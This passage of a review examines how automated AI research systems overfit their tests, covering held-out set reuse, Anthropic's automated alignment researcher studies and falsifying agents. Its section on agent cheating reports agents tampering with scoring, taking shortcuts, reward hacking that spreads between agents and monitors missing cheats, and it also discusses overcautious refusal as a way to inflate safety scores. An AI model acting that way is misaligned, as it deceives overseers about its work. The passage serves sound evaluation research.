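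It is also puzzling that the score fell from 17.2% to 15.1% when neutral backgrounds were added. With four equally common classes, guessing would give 25%. A network that relies on the background can score lower than that if the backgrounds are associated with the wrong shapes, which would explain the first score of 14.5%. But neutral backgrounds aren't associated with any shape, so adding them should have brought the score closer to 25%.

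The tables have no error bars, and the appendix lists a single random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the network's starting weights. Robustness can vary widely with the seed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often researchers could prove that small changes to an image would not alter a network's answer. This rate had a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds. The tests in DASES measure a different kind of robustness, but the three-point gain from the final L2 penalty could still be due to chance.

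The network trained with FNG-CE, the accepted loss, still misclassified 45.7% of the images in the last suite. If the groups in the worst-group test covered the whole suite, the worst group's error rate was at least that high, so the limit for that test must have been very lenient. FNG-CE may rely on shape more than the other losses do, but 54.3% accuracy does not show that its network recognises shapes reliably. Human accuracy on the same images would show how much room for improvement remains.

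### Fitting a loss to a series of suites

Replacing a fixed suite with a growing one does not prevent overfitting if the proposer learns from every failure. After the tester built a suite that combined several difficulties, the proposer tried nine losses against it, with a diagnosis of each failure. The ninth, FNG-CE, passed. By then the suite was no longer a held-out test, so passing it was much weaker evidence than passing on the first attempt would have been.

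The expanded suite contained all the old tests, and only the tester's last additions were new to FNG-CE, so the drop of 0.1 points is hard to interpret. If the new images made up a fifth of the suite, FNG-CE did almost as well on them as on the rest, but if they made up only 1%, its accuracy on them was about ten points lower.

*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) argues that an automated search needs two separate kinds of evaluation, one to guide the search and one to determine whether it has discovered anything. The search may exploit the first, so the second has to be something it could not optimise against, such as a hidden test or a replication. DASES uses the same test suites for both. A second tester could have built another suite under the same rules and used it only once, after the search had ended.

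The order of the attacks also makes comparisons unfair. The tester designed the combined difficulties after studying cross-entropy with L2, so the low score of that loss partly reflects its being the target. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* when they used each of 18 language models in turn to select difficult questions. The selected questions were harder for nearly every model, especially those built on the model that selected them, and the ranking of the models changed with the selector. A suite built against one candidate can refute it, but a fair comparison would require attacking every candidate equally hard and then running all of them on every suite.

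Keeping the old tests does have one benefit, because a new loss could repair one weakness by reopening another, and the old tests would catch that. Shirali and colleagues studied a similar problem in a process where researchers train a model, add its mistakes to the data and train again. They proved that progress can stall after three rounds, because later models may forget what earlier ones had learned. The proof does not apply directly to DASES, where the network never trains on the test images.

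### Results on real images

Real photographs are a better check on overfitting because they were not used in the search. Li and colleagues trained two standard networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with cross-entropy, cross-entropy with L2, or FNG-CE. They made 13 comparisons on seven image datasets, using six of the datasets twice. FNG-CE had the highest accuracy in all 13.

Its lead over cross-entropy was below one percentage point in 12 of the 13, and the median was 0.47. Chance could explain some of these gains. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a common set of small photographs, and found that changing the random seed could easily shift accuracy by half a point. FNG-CE's gains on CIFAR-10 were 0.47 and 0.52 points. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, Picard measured a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, so FNG-CE's gain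 of 0.83 there is less likely to be due to chance. But Picard's ImageNet networks all started from the same pretrained weights, which probably reduced the variation.

If every comparison were an independent coin toss, FNG-CE would win all 13 only once in 8,192 tries. The comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse datasets and the seed, but FNG-CE is probably slightly better under these training conditions. The conditions were fairly undemanding, since with cross-entropy the two networks reached 86.4% and 87.4% on CIFAR-10, while Picard's nine-layer network averaged 90.7%. Extra penalties may help less when training is already good.

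These results make it unlikely that FNG-CE works only on the artificial images. They do not show that it makes networks rely on shape, because ordinary photographs show objects against their usual backgrounds. Its largest gain, 3.72 points, came on a dataset of textures, where the task is not to recognise an object's shape. This suggests that the penalties help in a general way, rather than in the specific way the tester had selected for.

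Another reason for caution is that cross-entropy with L2 beat plain cross-entropy by 14.7 points on the suite that varied how the shapes looked, but was less accurate in 12 of the 13 comparisons on real images. The artificial suite and the photographs therefore measure different things, and success on one is weak evidence of success on the other. The artificial tests may still be valid, since a network can become more robust while losing some ordinary accuracy.

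*Noise or Signal* (2020) had already introduced a more direct test, using versions of ImageNet photographs with the backgrounds swapped. With the most misleading background, models misclassified up to 87.5% of images even though they had recognised the foreground correctly. Li and colleagues could have trained networks with each loss and compared them on those images.

### When the tester may stop

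DASES accepted FNG-CE when the tester could not find another serious weakness. Li and colleagues claim only that the loss survived every valid attack their tester could make within its budget, not that it has no other serious weaknesses. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) similarly treats the results of adversarial tests of AI products as evidence only about the particular search that produced them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, partly because testers with limited access or resources often miss bugs.

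The DASES search shows how a tester can run out of tests too early. If it had considered only backgrounds, it might have found nothing more to try against cross-entropy. It then changed how the shapes looked, which lowered cross-entropy's score by 12.2 points.

If the tests are random, statistics can help a tester decide when to stop. If a share q of possible tests would reveal a flaw, the chance that k independent tests all miss it is (1 − q)ᵏ. For a flaw that 1% of tests reveal, this chance is 37% after 100 tests and 5% after 300. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) uses this formula to stop testing once the expected number of undiscovered flaws falls below a chosen target. With three flaws, each revealed by 1% of tests, the expected number still undiscovered after 300 tests would be 0.15. The calculation requires a list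 of possible flaws and a minimum value of q for each, so it cannot cover a flaw that nobody has thought of.

*STADS* (2018) does without a list by borrowing a method from ecology. An ecologist who has seen many species only once can expect to find more. A software tester can likewise estimate the chance that the next test triggers a new behaviour by counting the behaviours seen exactly once and dividing by the number of tests. If 1,000 tests have triggered five behaviours only once, that chance is about 0.5%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no error has appeared so far, this figure is also an upper limit on the chance that the next test exposes one.

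But that chance applies only to the next test from the same generator. If the generator only swaps backgrounds, the estimate can approach zero while the network still fails on outlines. DASES depends on its tester inventing new kinds of test, and neither formula estimates how likely the tester is to invent one. *MOSAIC* (2026) uses a simpler rule when generating difficult problems for algorithms, stopping after a set number of rounds without improvement. This limits how long the search runs but does not measure what it has missed.

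Planting flaws would provide some of the missing evidence. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) planted defects to find out which ones its automatic checks would accept. The checks accepted all seven tests written to prove nothing, then rejected all seven after the researchers added a check for such tests. For DASES, researchers could train networks to rely on a hidden cue, such as the shape's position in the image, and see whether the tester discovers it. If the tester missed the cue in 40% of these networks and never reported a weakness in a sound one, it would be 2.5 times as likely to find nothing in a sound network as in a flawed one. Finding nothing would then raise a 20% prior probability that a network is sound to about 38%.

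In a laboratory, the tester could rarely run 300 experiments, and its budget would often run out before it had tried all its ideas. *Janus* (2026) describes a system for problems where evaluations are similarly limited. A language model writes programs that use little compute to predict how well each candidate will do, and the system keeps or drops these programs after checking their predictions against real evaluations. A laboratory tester could use similar tests to decide which experiments to run, but a hypothesis that passed only those tests would still need an experiment.

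## Anthropic's automated researchers: optimising against a fixed score

DASES kept adding tests while it searched. In two 2026 studies from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, people chose the tests in advance and agents searched for methods that scored well on them. The researchers then tried the winning methods on data, models and audits not used in the search, to see how much their success depended on the original tests.

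### The April study: one task, unlimited scoring

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Weak-to-strong supervision imitates this on a small scale. A weak language model labels examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The goal is to find a training method that lets the stronger model outperform the weaker one.

The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

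PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy).

The best accuracy is what the stronger model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best accuracy is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher model with half a billion parameters and a student model with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, working a total of about 800 hours at a cost of roughly $18,000. The agents could invent methods and worked far more hours, so the comparison does not show that they are better researchers per hour of work.

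The agents never saw the test labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned the PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this "essentially" turned the test set into a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods. The figure of 0.97 therefore shows how well the search went but may overstate how well the method works on new data. Some agents also raised their scores through shortcuts that did not solve the problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

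To check whether the methods worked elsewhere, the researchers applied the two best to mathematics and coding, where the task is to judge whether a solution is right. They could adjust a method's settings but not the method itself. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. It relied heavily on the judgement the strong model had before training, and that judgement was much poorer for code.

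The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly by asking the strong model which reply it prefers, and corrects the labels before training. On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct much, and Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences in too simple a way. The result is therefore only weak evidence against this method, and it doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would work on a production model.

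A held-out test also has to be free of the patterns that methods can exploit in the original data. The mathematics and coding datasets each had a second test set with harder questions or questions from another source. Methods that exploited patterns in the original data did well on these sets too, because they contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues conclude that future studies should test methods on entirely new datasets.

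### The August study: several benchmarks at once

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open-weight models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model.

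The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the program calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these shares, which a low share on any one benchmark reduces more than it would an ordinary average. For example, a method that closes 80%, 80% and 0% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 0, while a method that closes 40% of each gap gets 40% on both measures.

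The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The researchers then ran an audit called Petri, in which one AI model invents new scenarios and talks to the trained model for up to five turns, and a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every problem and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

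Chen and colleagues kept track of which tests had influenced which choices. From the methods that led the search, they chose the one that did best on the hidden benchmark for the audit. The hidden benchmark therefore served as a validation set, and the audit remained an untouched test.

For two of the problems, they also audited methods from lower down the ranking. Lower audit scores are better.

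| Rank in the search | Deception | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods from the middle of the ranking had already achieved nearly all of the improvement. Further progress up the ranking may have been overfitting to the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could reach, or that the gains continue too slowly to detect with four methods.

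A check on general ability was meant to catch methods that improved behaviour by damaging the model. It rejected a method only if the drop on one of three ability tests was statistically clear. With 200 to 300 questions per test, this usually required a drop of 11 to 13 points. On the instruction-following test, models trained with the ten winning methods all scored lower than the untrained model, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. All ten methods still passed, so the check could rule out a collapse in ability but could miss a substantial loss.

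Another check, for refusing too many harmless requests, mattered more. In a larger run, agents trained a 32-billion-parameter model on ten safety problems together. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0 but failed this check, and the best version that passed every check scored 21.6. Refusing more requests was an easy way to raise the safety score, and the researchers had added the check for it in advance. A fixed score does not protect against side effects that nobody anticipated.

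### Which differences explain the better transfer?

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Nine, Claude Opus 4.6 | Five per problem, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Score to optimise | One task | Three to five benchmarks together |
| What agents submitted | Predictions for the test examples | A trained model |
| Scoring | Unlimited | 44 to 221 methods per problem |
| New tests | Mathematics, coding, Claude Sonnet 4 | Hidden benchmark, audit, larger models |

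The best evidence concerns the number of benchmarks, because Chen and colleagues repeated part of their study with only one. For hidden instructions, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on the benchmark it was optimised for. On two others from the usual set, it closed the gap by 2% and widened it by 12%. But it closed 69% of the gap on the hidden benchmark, so anyone who had checked only that one would have wrongly concluded that the method worked in general.

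They then ran three larger teams on jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) and gave each team a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but its winning method changed the average score on three benchmarks it had not seen by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since these agents worked under much the same conditions as those in the main study, a stronger model alone cannot explain why the main study's methods transferred.

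The form of the submission probably helped too. An agent that submits predictions can adjust its answer to a single test question. In August, the agents never saw the test questions and had to change the model's behaviour. A monitor also read their code before any training began.

But the August test was also easier. The August methods had to beat an untrained model on the same kind of bad behaviour, whereas the April methods had to work on a different task. By the August standard, the best April method transferred to both mathematics and coding. The step to Claude Sonnet 4 was also much bigger than the step to an open model 4.7 times larger.

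Chen and colleagues also experimented on a production-scale model, but this did not test whether a method developed on one model would transfer to another. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data directly for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The experiment used Petri for both the score being optimised and the final result, so it had no held-out test.

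### How a held-out set wears out

Every returned score reveals a little about the test labels. A search can collect this information without getting any better at the task.

Suppose a held-out set has 1,000 examples, each with a label of 0 or 1. Someone submits 400 complete sets of random guesses. By chance, about half of them score slightly above 50% and the rest slightly below. Reversing every guess in the low-scoring sets turns a score of 48% into 52% and raises the average score across all sets to 51.3%. The person then takes a majority vote of the 400 sets as the final answer for each example.

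On a typical example, about 205 of the 400 votes are now correct, compared with the 200 expected by chance. The number of correct votes has a standard deviation of about 10, so the majority is right on about 69% of the examples. On new examples the votes are still random, so true accuracy stays at 50%.

With k sets of guesses and n examples, the vote scores approximately

Φ(√(2k / πn)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For 1,000 examples, this gives the following results.

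| Sets of guesses | Score on the held-out set | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 55% | 50% |
| 100 | 60% | 50% |
| 400 | 69% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 84% | 50% |

Picking the single best of the 400 sets would give only about 55%. Combining information from all the scores is much more damaging than choosing the highest one. A search does something similar, though less efficiently, when it keeps the changes that raised the score and drops the others.

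The score depends on the ratio of submissions to examples, so it takes few submissions to overfit a small set. If a biologist scores analysis methods on 40 genes whose roles are known, 16 sets of guesses are enough to reach a score of 69%.

The August agents could not vote on individual examples, but choosing the best of many noisy scores still inflates the result. If 150 methods all have a 50% chance of getting each of 200 questions right, the luckiest will score about 59%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their top scores. The bias does not affect the top method's result on the hidden benchmark, because that benchmark was not used to choose the method.

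Machine-learning competitions face the same problem when they show entrants a running score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, note that the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Their alternative reports a new score only when an entry clearly beats the entrant's previous best. For k submissions and n test examples, its error is at most proportional to the cube root of log(k)/n, so it barely rises as submissions accumulate. But *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) estimates that guaranteeing an error of 0.01 takes about a million test examples, and points out that the method fails if one entrant can open a new account for each submission. Agents that share their results, like the nine in the April study, would therefore have to count as one entrant.

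### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, developed a method called Thresholdout that lets people use one held-out set many times. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can reach the held-out data only through a program. For each candidate, the program does the following:

1. It compares the candidate's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data.
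2. If the two are close, it returns the training score. The analyst already knows that number, so the only new information is that the candidate did not overfit.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so nobody can work out individual labels by testing where it is. The approach comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics so that no single person's data noticeably changes the result. If no single example affects the answers much, a search cannot fit itself to particular examples.

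With high probability, every answer is within a chosen margin of the candidate's true score, even if the analyst used all the earlier answers to design that candidate. This guarantee holds until the number of overfitted candidates reaches the budget. The number of non-overfitted candidates it covers can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set.

In a demonstration, Dwork and colleagues created 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label unrelated to them. The analyst chose 500 measurements that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into one predictor. Its accuracy on an ordinary held-out set was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the estimated accuracy stayed within about four points of the true figure. In a second version, 20 of the measurements were weakly related to the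 label, and the analyst still found a good predictor when using Thresholdout.

The demonstration used less noise than the proof requires. By the proof's formula, judging 1,000 candidates to within ten points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, would take about 17 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues say that these values are not meant for direct use. In practice, Thresholdout is therefore a sensible precaution, but researchers have to check its protection on fresh data.

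### Limits for agents that write their own tests

Thresholdout protects only data that the search has not seen, so it cannot protect tests that the agent wrote itself. A separate tester could hide its tests from the proposer, but Thresholdout's guarantee also assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed source. If the tester aims each new test at weaknesses it found in the last candidate, that assumption fails, and there is no fixed "true score" for Thresholdout's answers to stay close to.

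The method keeps the reported score close to what the candidate would score on endless data of the same kind, but it does not correct a bad test. If every example contains the same misleading pattern, or the tester shares the proposer's mistake about the right answer, the score on endless data will be wrong too.

Another result from Dwork and colleagues suits a hidden test suite better, because it requires no assumption about how the data arose. It bounds overfitting by counting the sequences of answers that a proposer could receive. Suppose each false candidate, if fixed in advance, has at most a 1% chance of passing a randomly chosen suite. The proposer hears only "fail" until a candidate passes, and then testing stops. Every answer before the first pass is the same, so the proposer could have planned all its revisions beforehand. The chance that any of 20 false candidates passes is therefore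 at most 20%, however the proposer revises them.

If the suite instead returns a detailed score, such as a number out of 1,000, two submissions can produce about a million different pairs of scores. The proposer can plan a different revision for each pair, so the argument no longer gives a useful limit.

Even pass-or-fail answers help only if a false candidate is unlikely to pass. In the earlier experiment with software patches, hiding the test and its error messages made no clear difference, probably because the tests were too weak to catch many wrong patches.

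### How often current agents cheat

Statistical protection also fails if an agent gets around the test. The safety startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). The figures for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

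| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A low rate of cheating per run can still matter in a long search. If each run has an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheat in 150 runs is 70%. At 4.1%, it is over 99%. A search that keeps the highest score will tend to select cheats that raise the score.

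In the August study, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and excluded them. Only one of the 39 had reached the top three in its search. The true number may be higher, because they relied on an AI monitor to flag suspicious attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar monitor in its own evaluations and treats the rates as lower bounds. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

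Cheating may also spread between agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The cheating carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

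Both Anthropic studies gave the agents a shared forum. Removing it in the August study lowered the best score for sycophancy from 23% to 17%, although each version was run only once. Separating the agents might stop cheats from spreading but also slow the search.

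## AIGS, TRIAGE and Propose-Critique-Falsify: does a falsifying agent reduce false findings?

In Anthropic's studies, people chose the tests before the search began. Some research systems instead have a separate agent choose the tests and try to refute each claim before the system reports it. Such an agent is useful if it lowers the share of reported claims that are false without discarding most of the true ones.

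### Counting false findings and missed truths

The false discovery rate is the share of accepted claims that are false. The false negative rate is the share of true claims that the tester does not accept, including those it labels "uncertain". POPPER's error control instead limits the share of false claims that POPPER accepts.

The table shows how six imaginary testers might treat the same 100 claims, of which 20 are true and 80 are false.

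| Tester | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | False discovery rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 80 | 80% | 0% |
| Lenient | 19 | 40 | 68% | 5% |
| Discriminating | 16 | 4 | 20% | 20% |
| Strict | 5 | 1 | 17% | 75% |
| Almost always "uncertain" | 1 | 0 | 0% | 95% |
| Always "uncertain" | 0 | 0 | 0 ÷ 0 | 100% |

The fifth tester makes no false discoveries, but it finds only one of the 20 true claims and leaves the other 99 claims unsettled. The last tester accepts nothing, so its false discovery rate is undefined. Statisticians usually count this case as zero, which would give a perfect score to a tester that does no work.

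"Uncertain" can still be the right verdict. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) argue in *Knowing When Not to Answer* that an unsupported conclusion can do more harm in science than no conclusion. If accepting a false claim does four times as much harm as accepting a true one does good, a tester should accept only claims with more than an 80% chance of being true. The last tester in the table gives the same answer whether the evidence is strong or missing, so it is not cautious in this sense.

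The meaning of "refuted" also varies. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), "refuted" covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that lack substantive evidence. Error rates from two systems are therefore comparable only if the systems define their verdicts the same way.

### AIGS: removing one factor at a time

An early system with a separate falsifying agent comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AIGS*, short for AI-generated science. Their prototype does machine-learning research in two phases. In the first, one agent proposes a method, another runs it and a third reviews the results, over several rounds. The falsification agent then receives the full log of proposals, results and reviews, and works as follows:

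1. It picks neighbouring rounds between which performance rose or fell the most.
2. It proposes a factor that might explain the change.
3. It plans a limited number of ablation experiments, each meant to remove one factor from the method and leave the rest alone.
4. It runs the method several times with and without the factor, then decides whether the factor matters.

If performance stays the same without the factor, the factor probably did not cause the improvement. The repeated runs matter because the largest change among many rounds is likely to be partly luck.

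In one case, the system had to select good training examples for a chatbot by writing criteria that a language model could use to rate them. The falsification agent proposed that context and specificity were important. To test this, it removed criteria related to them and ran each version twice.

| Version | Validation benchmark | Test benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| With the criteria | 6.48 and 6.54 | 4.06 and 3.97 |
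| Without them | 7.16 and 6.75 | 4.11 and 4.11 |

The chatbot did slightly better without the criteria, which is evidence against the candidate. But the average difference on the test benchmark is only 0.10, about the same as the 0.09 difference between the two runs of the unchanged version. The agent had also removed three criteria at once, including one that merely called for ablation studies.

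It then announced a new "scientific discovery", that overemphasising context and specificity may not always improve performance. It drew this claim from the runs that counted against the first one and did not test it in any further experiment. The new claim is also so vague that hardly any result could contradict it.

Researchers who had published at leading conferences rated 20 samples of the falsification process on a scale from 0 to 2. The agent averaged 1.80 for the importance of the factor it chose, 1.00 for whether the experiment suited the hypothesis, and 0.95 for whether the conclusion was correct. Published papers scored 2.00 on all three. The agent was therefore much better at choosing factors to test than at designing experiments or drawing correct conclusions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the language model was too weak or that the prompts lacked good examples of experimental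 design.

Almost every run produced a discovery, compared with 29% of runs of AI Scientist, an earlier automated research system. But this rate counts discoveries whether or not they are correct. Liu and colleagues did not measure the false discovery rate or run the system without its falsification agent, so we can't tell from the study whether the agent reduced false findings.

### TRIAGE: attacking proposed drug targets

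More than 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because acting on the chosen target, such as a protein, proves ineffective or unsafe. In *TRIAGE*, a 2026 system by Xing, one agent nominates targets and two others challenge them. One challenger retrieves evidence, and the other uses computer analyses to predict what disturbing the target would do.

Xing evaluated TRIAGE on the outcomes of past trials and on public biomedical databases. The published abstract gives no results.

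Accuracy alone would be a poor measure of a tester, since one that rejected every target would be right more than 90% of the time. Suppose 10 of 100 targets would succeed, and a tester rejects one of those and 54 of the 90 that would fail. The false discovery rate falls only from 90% to 80%, but the developer can run 45 trials instead of 100 and still find nine of the ten successful targets. Even a weak tester could therefore be valuable if it seldom rejects a good target.

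Past trials are also an imperfect standard, because a drug can fail when the dose is too low even if the target was right. The language model may have learned the outcomes in training and "refute" a failed target from memory. Trials that ended after the model's training would be a fairer test.

*RareAgent* (2025) describes a similar design for finding existing drugs that could treat rare diseases. One agent collects supporting evidence and a "Skeptic" collects refuting evidence, such as safety concerns. A falsifying agent has to treat safety concerns separately, because they may be a good reason not to use a drug but do not refute the claim that it acts on the disease.

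### Propose-Critique-Falsify: too strict or too lenient

The benchmark *Propose, Critique, Falsify* (2026) measures the false discovery rate directly. It tests whether multi-agent systems can lower that rate in three domains: checking biomedical claims, artificial statistical experiments, and judging whether a scientific idea is new.

The same kind of pipeline had different effects on the benchmark's five models. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious, answering "uncertain" so often that false negatives rose sharply and the false discovery rate was undefined in many conditions. GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every claim, and its false discovery rate was 0.75.

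The published abstract doesn't report sample sizes, baseline results without the pipeline, or how many of the claims were false. But if a tester accepts every claim, its false discovery rate equals the share of claims that are false. So if GPT-5.4 accepted nearly all of them, about three-quarters must have been false, and its verdicts did almost nothing to show which ones.

When models repeatedly refined their own work, the false discovery rate rose for all of them. The abstract gives no reason, but resubmitting rejected claims could be enough to cause this. Take the table's 100 claims, 20 true and 80 false, and a tester that accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. In the first round, it accepts 18 true and 8 false claims, a false discovery rate of 31%. Now suppose the proposer rewords every rejected claim without changing its meaning, and the tester tests each one again, independently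 of the earlier result. After three rounds, the tester has accepted all 20 true claims and about 22 false ones, a rate of 52%. The later rounds add mostly false claims because only two true ones are left after the first.

Revision can lower the rate of false findings if it corrects the claims, but the model usually needs new evidence to correct them. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) warns that a model criticising its own claim may only repeat it.

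*Propose, Critique, Falsify* concludes that better pipeline design alone cannot remove these biases. Results from five models are weak evidence for such a general claim, and *Triage-PiEvo* (2026), which is unrelated to TRIAGE, reports evidence against it. It adds a gate that findings must pass before the agents can build on them. In simulations with built-in shortcuts, agents without the gate accepted about six misleading findings per run, and their true score on a held-out test fell by 0.027. With the gate, they accepted none, and the true score rose by 0.209. In another experiment, the system recovered all 144 true mechanisms that the researchers had planted, so the gate does not simply reject everything. However, real research may contain kinds of false findings that these simulations did not include.

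### Measuring both kinds of error

A lenient tester often accepts the proposer's account of the problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they objected to right ones. In 85% to 100% of the reviews that endorsed a wrong answer, the critic had adopted the proposer's framing instead of checking it. Agents also judge their own work leniently. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 64 submissions from nine research agents and found that the agents often treated a limited check as proof that they had met a broader requirement.

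A strict tester can look better than it is because it reports more errors. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) applied several automatic checkers to the same AI-written texts. The most lenient one flagged about 3% of the citations as unsupported, and a strict one flagged 14% to 18%. But on examples with known answers, the strict checkers accepted only a quarter of the claims that had support, so part of the increase came from rejecting good citations.

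One solution is a score that penalises both needless caution and confident mistakes. In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) had agents measure the thermal properties of a material by heating it and fitting a simulator to the results. For each property, the agent gives a range it is 95% sure contains the true value. The score, where lower is better, is the range's width plus 40 times its distance from the true value, both on a logarithmic scale. The distance is zero if the range contains the true value. The table shows three possible answers when the true conductivity is 0.70.

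| Reported range | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.68–0.72 | 0.025 |
| 0.35–1.40 | 0.60 |
| 1.15–1.25 | 8.66 |

The vague second answer is penalized, but far less than the confident mistake. Nothing is wrong with the simulator in about 30% of the tasks, so an agent that always distrusts it also does badly.

In other tasks, the simulator leaves out some of the real physics, such as a glued joint in the sample. Seven of the nine models gave ranges that contained the true value only 20% to 62% of the time in these tasks. The figure was 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 99% for Claude Fable 5.2, both much newer than the models named in *Propose, Critique, Falsify*. Astra's ranges were no wider than those of Claude Opus 5.5, but its typical error was about 0.2%, compared with 17% for Opus. Astra and Fable designed experiments in which the flawed simulator was still accurate, for example by heating the sample gently.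 Asking the other models for wider ranges did not help. A tester that is often wrong may therefore need better experiments more than instructions to be cautious.

### Stating the refuting result in advance

Scientists preregister a study by publishing the prediction and the planned test before running it, to guard against changing either one later. *Reproducibility* (2025) explains that this lets reviewers distinguish a prediction from an explanation thought of after seeing the data.

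For the VAV1 hypothesis, an agent could register a rule that the hypothesis passes if cells without VAV1 make at least 30% less interleukin-2 and is refuted if the drop is under 10%. Anything in between is "uncertain". The test is void if more than 5% of the cells still have a working copy of the gene. This last condition deals with part of Duhem's problem, because it stops people from blaming poor editing only when they dislike the result.

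In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can write such plans. They gave four models 200 sets of related papers. For each set, a model had to propose a hypothesis, the smallest experiment that could test it, a measurement, and the results that would support or refute it. Another model compared the proposals in pairs.

The models rarely differed in whether their hypotheses were falsifiable. In an audit of 180 judgements, falsifiability alone decided the outcome only once. The quality of the experiment and the measurement mattered more. For instance, a proposal that measured the supposed cause beat one that relied on an overall score, which would have improved under many different explanations. Having to state a refuting result made proposals easier to check but did not make them better. Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so the study cannot show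 whether the plans would have exposed false hypotheses.

### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

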